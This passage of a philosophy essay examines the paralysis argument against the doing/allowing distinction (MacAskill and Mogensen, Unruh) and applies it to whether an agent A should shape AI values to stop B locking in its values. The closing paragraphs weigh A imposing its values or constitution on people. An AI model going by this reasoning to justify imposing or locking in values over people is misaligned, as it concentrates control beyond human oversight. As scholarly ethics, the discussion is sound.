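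### Harms nobody can foresee

These estimates leave out harms that nobody can foresee, which over centuries could be far larger than the foreseeable ones. MacAskill and Mogensen (2021) use such harms to argue against standard versions of the doctrine. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers. If you change enough people's days, some of them will conceive a child at a slightly different moment, and a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg. The different people born as a result will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others, and will also change who is born after them. Your drive may eventually cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

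MacAskill and Mogensen compare almost everything we do to shaking a sealed box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for shaking the box, but somebody's life is saved if the dice land on a low total, and somebody dies if they land on a high one. On standard views that give extra weight to doing harm, you ought not to shake the box, since the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. These views therefore imply that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd and that people who accept such views must revise them or accept a far more demanding morality.

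Somebody might reply that most of these deaths result from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator will choose freely how to use them, and would buy from a competitor if the dealer refused. It still seems that the dealer should refuse, and they think the best explanation is that selling the weapons would actively involve him in harming the victims.

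*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) gives a more promising reply. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is very likely to fall on the traffic, she puts the drivers in danger. Now suppose a rock is already on the rail and Ann replaces it with an identical one, which is just as likely to fall but will probably fall at a different moment. If the new rock hits somebody, Ann has done harm, but she hadn't raised any driver's risk beforehand. Unruh thinks the remote effects of everyday actions are like those of replacing the rock. For any particular person living two hundred years from now, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

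In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) explores the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm. This view removes the paralysis, because it makes the reason against going out no stronger than the reason against staying at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen had offered a counterexample to a similar reply. A town could buy an ambulance with a computer that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town would be more likely to survive, but buying it still seems wrong. Unruh answers that the ambulance does raise people's risk of one particular harm, and that reducing a different risk doesn't cancel this out. She compares it to a company whose products cause one kind of cancer and prevent another. But her answer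 depends on how finely we distinguish harms. If we counted every death on the road as the same harm, the ambulance might raise nobody's risk.

The paralysis argument is a weak reason for A to abstain when A can foresee what B will do. A's tax offices and railways change who is born whether or not A shapes AI values, so the argument, if it worked, would count against nearly everything A does. MacAskill and Mogensen's own response to the argument also supports acting. They suggest that we may act if we are trying to improve the very long-term future, because we can then weigh large expected benefits against the unforeseeable harms. Their examples are preventing engineered pandemics and mitigating climate change, but trying to stop B from locking in its values seems to qualify too. They admit that living this way would be extremely demanding.

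Unruh's reply doesn't support abstention as such either. Unruh sets aside remote effects that are as likely to help any given person as to harm them, but still counts the harms A can foresee. If A imposes its values on people who would otherwise have been left alone, it clearly raises their risk, and doing harm keeps its extra weight. For people who already had a 0.9 chance of living under B's values, how far that extra weight applies depends on what we count as the same harm. If the harm is living under values they can't refuse, A raises their risk only from 0.9 to 1, and the extra weight arguably applies only to that increase. But if learning to revere A's constitution and learning to obey B are different harms, like the two cancers, A exposes these people to a new harm and has to justify the whole of that risk.
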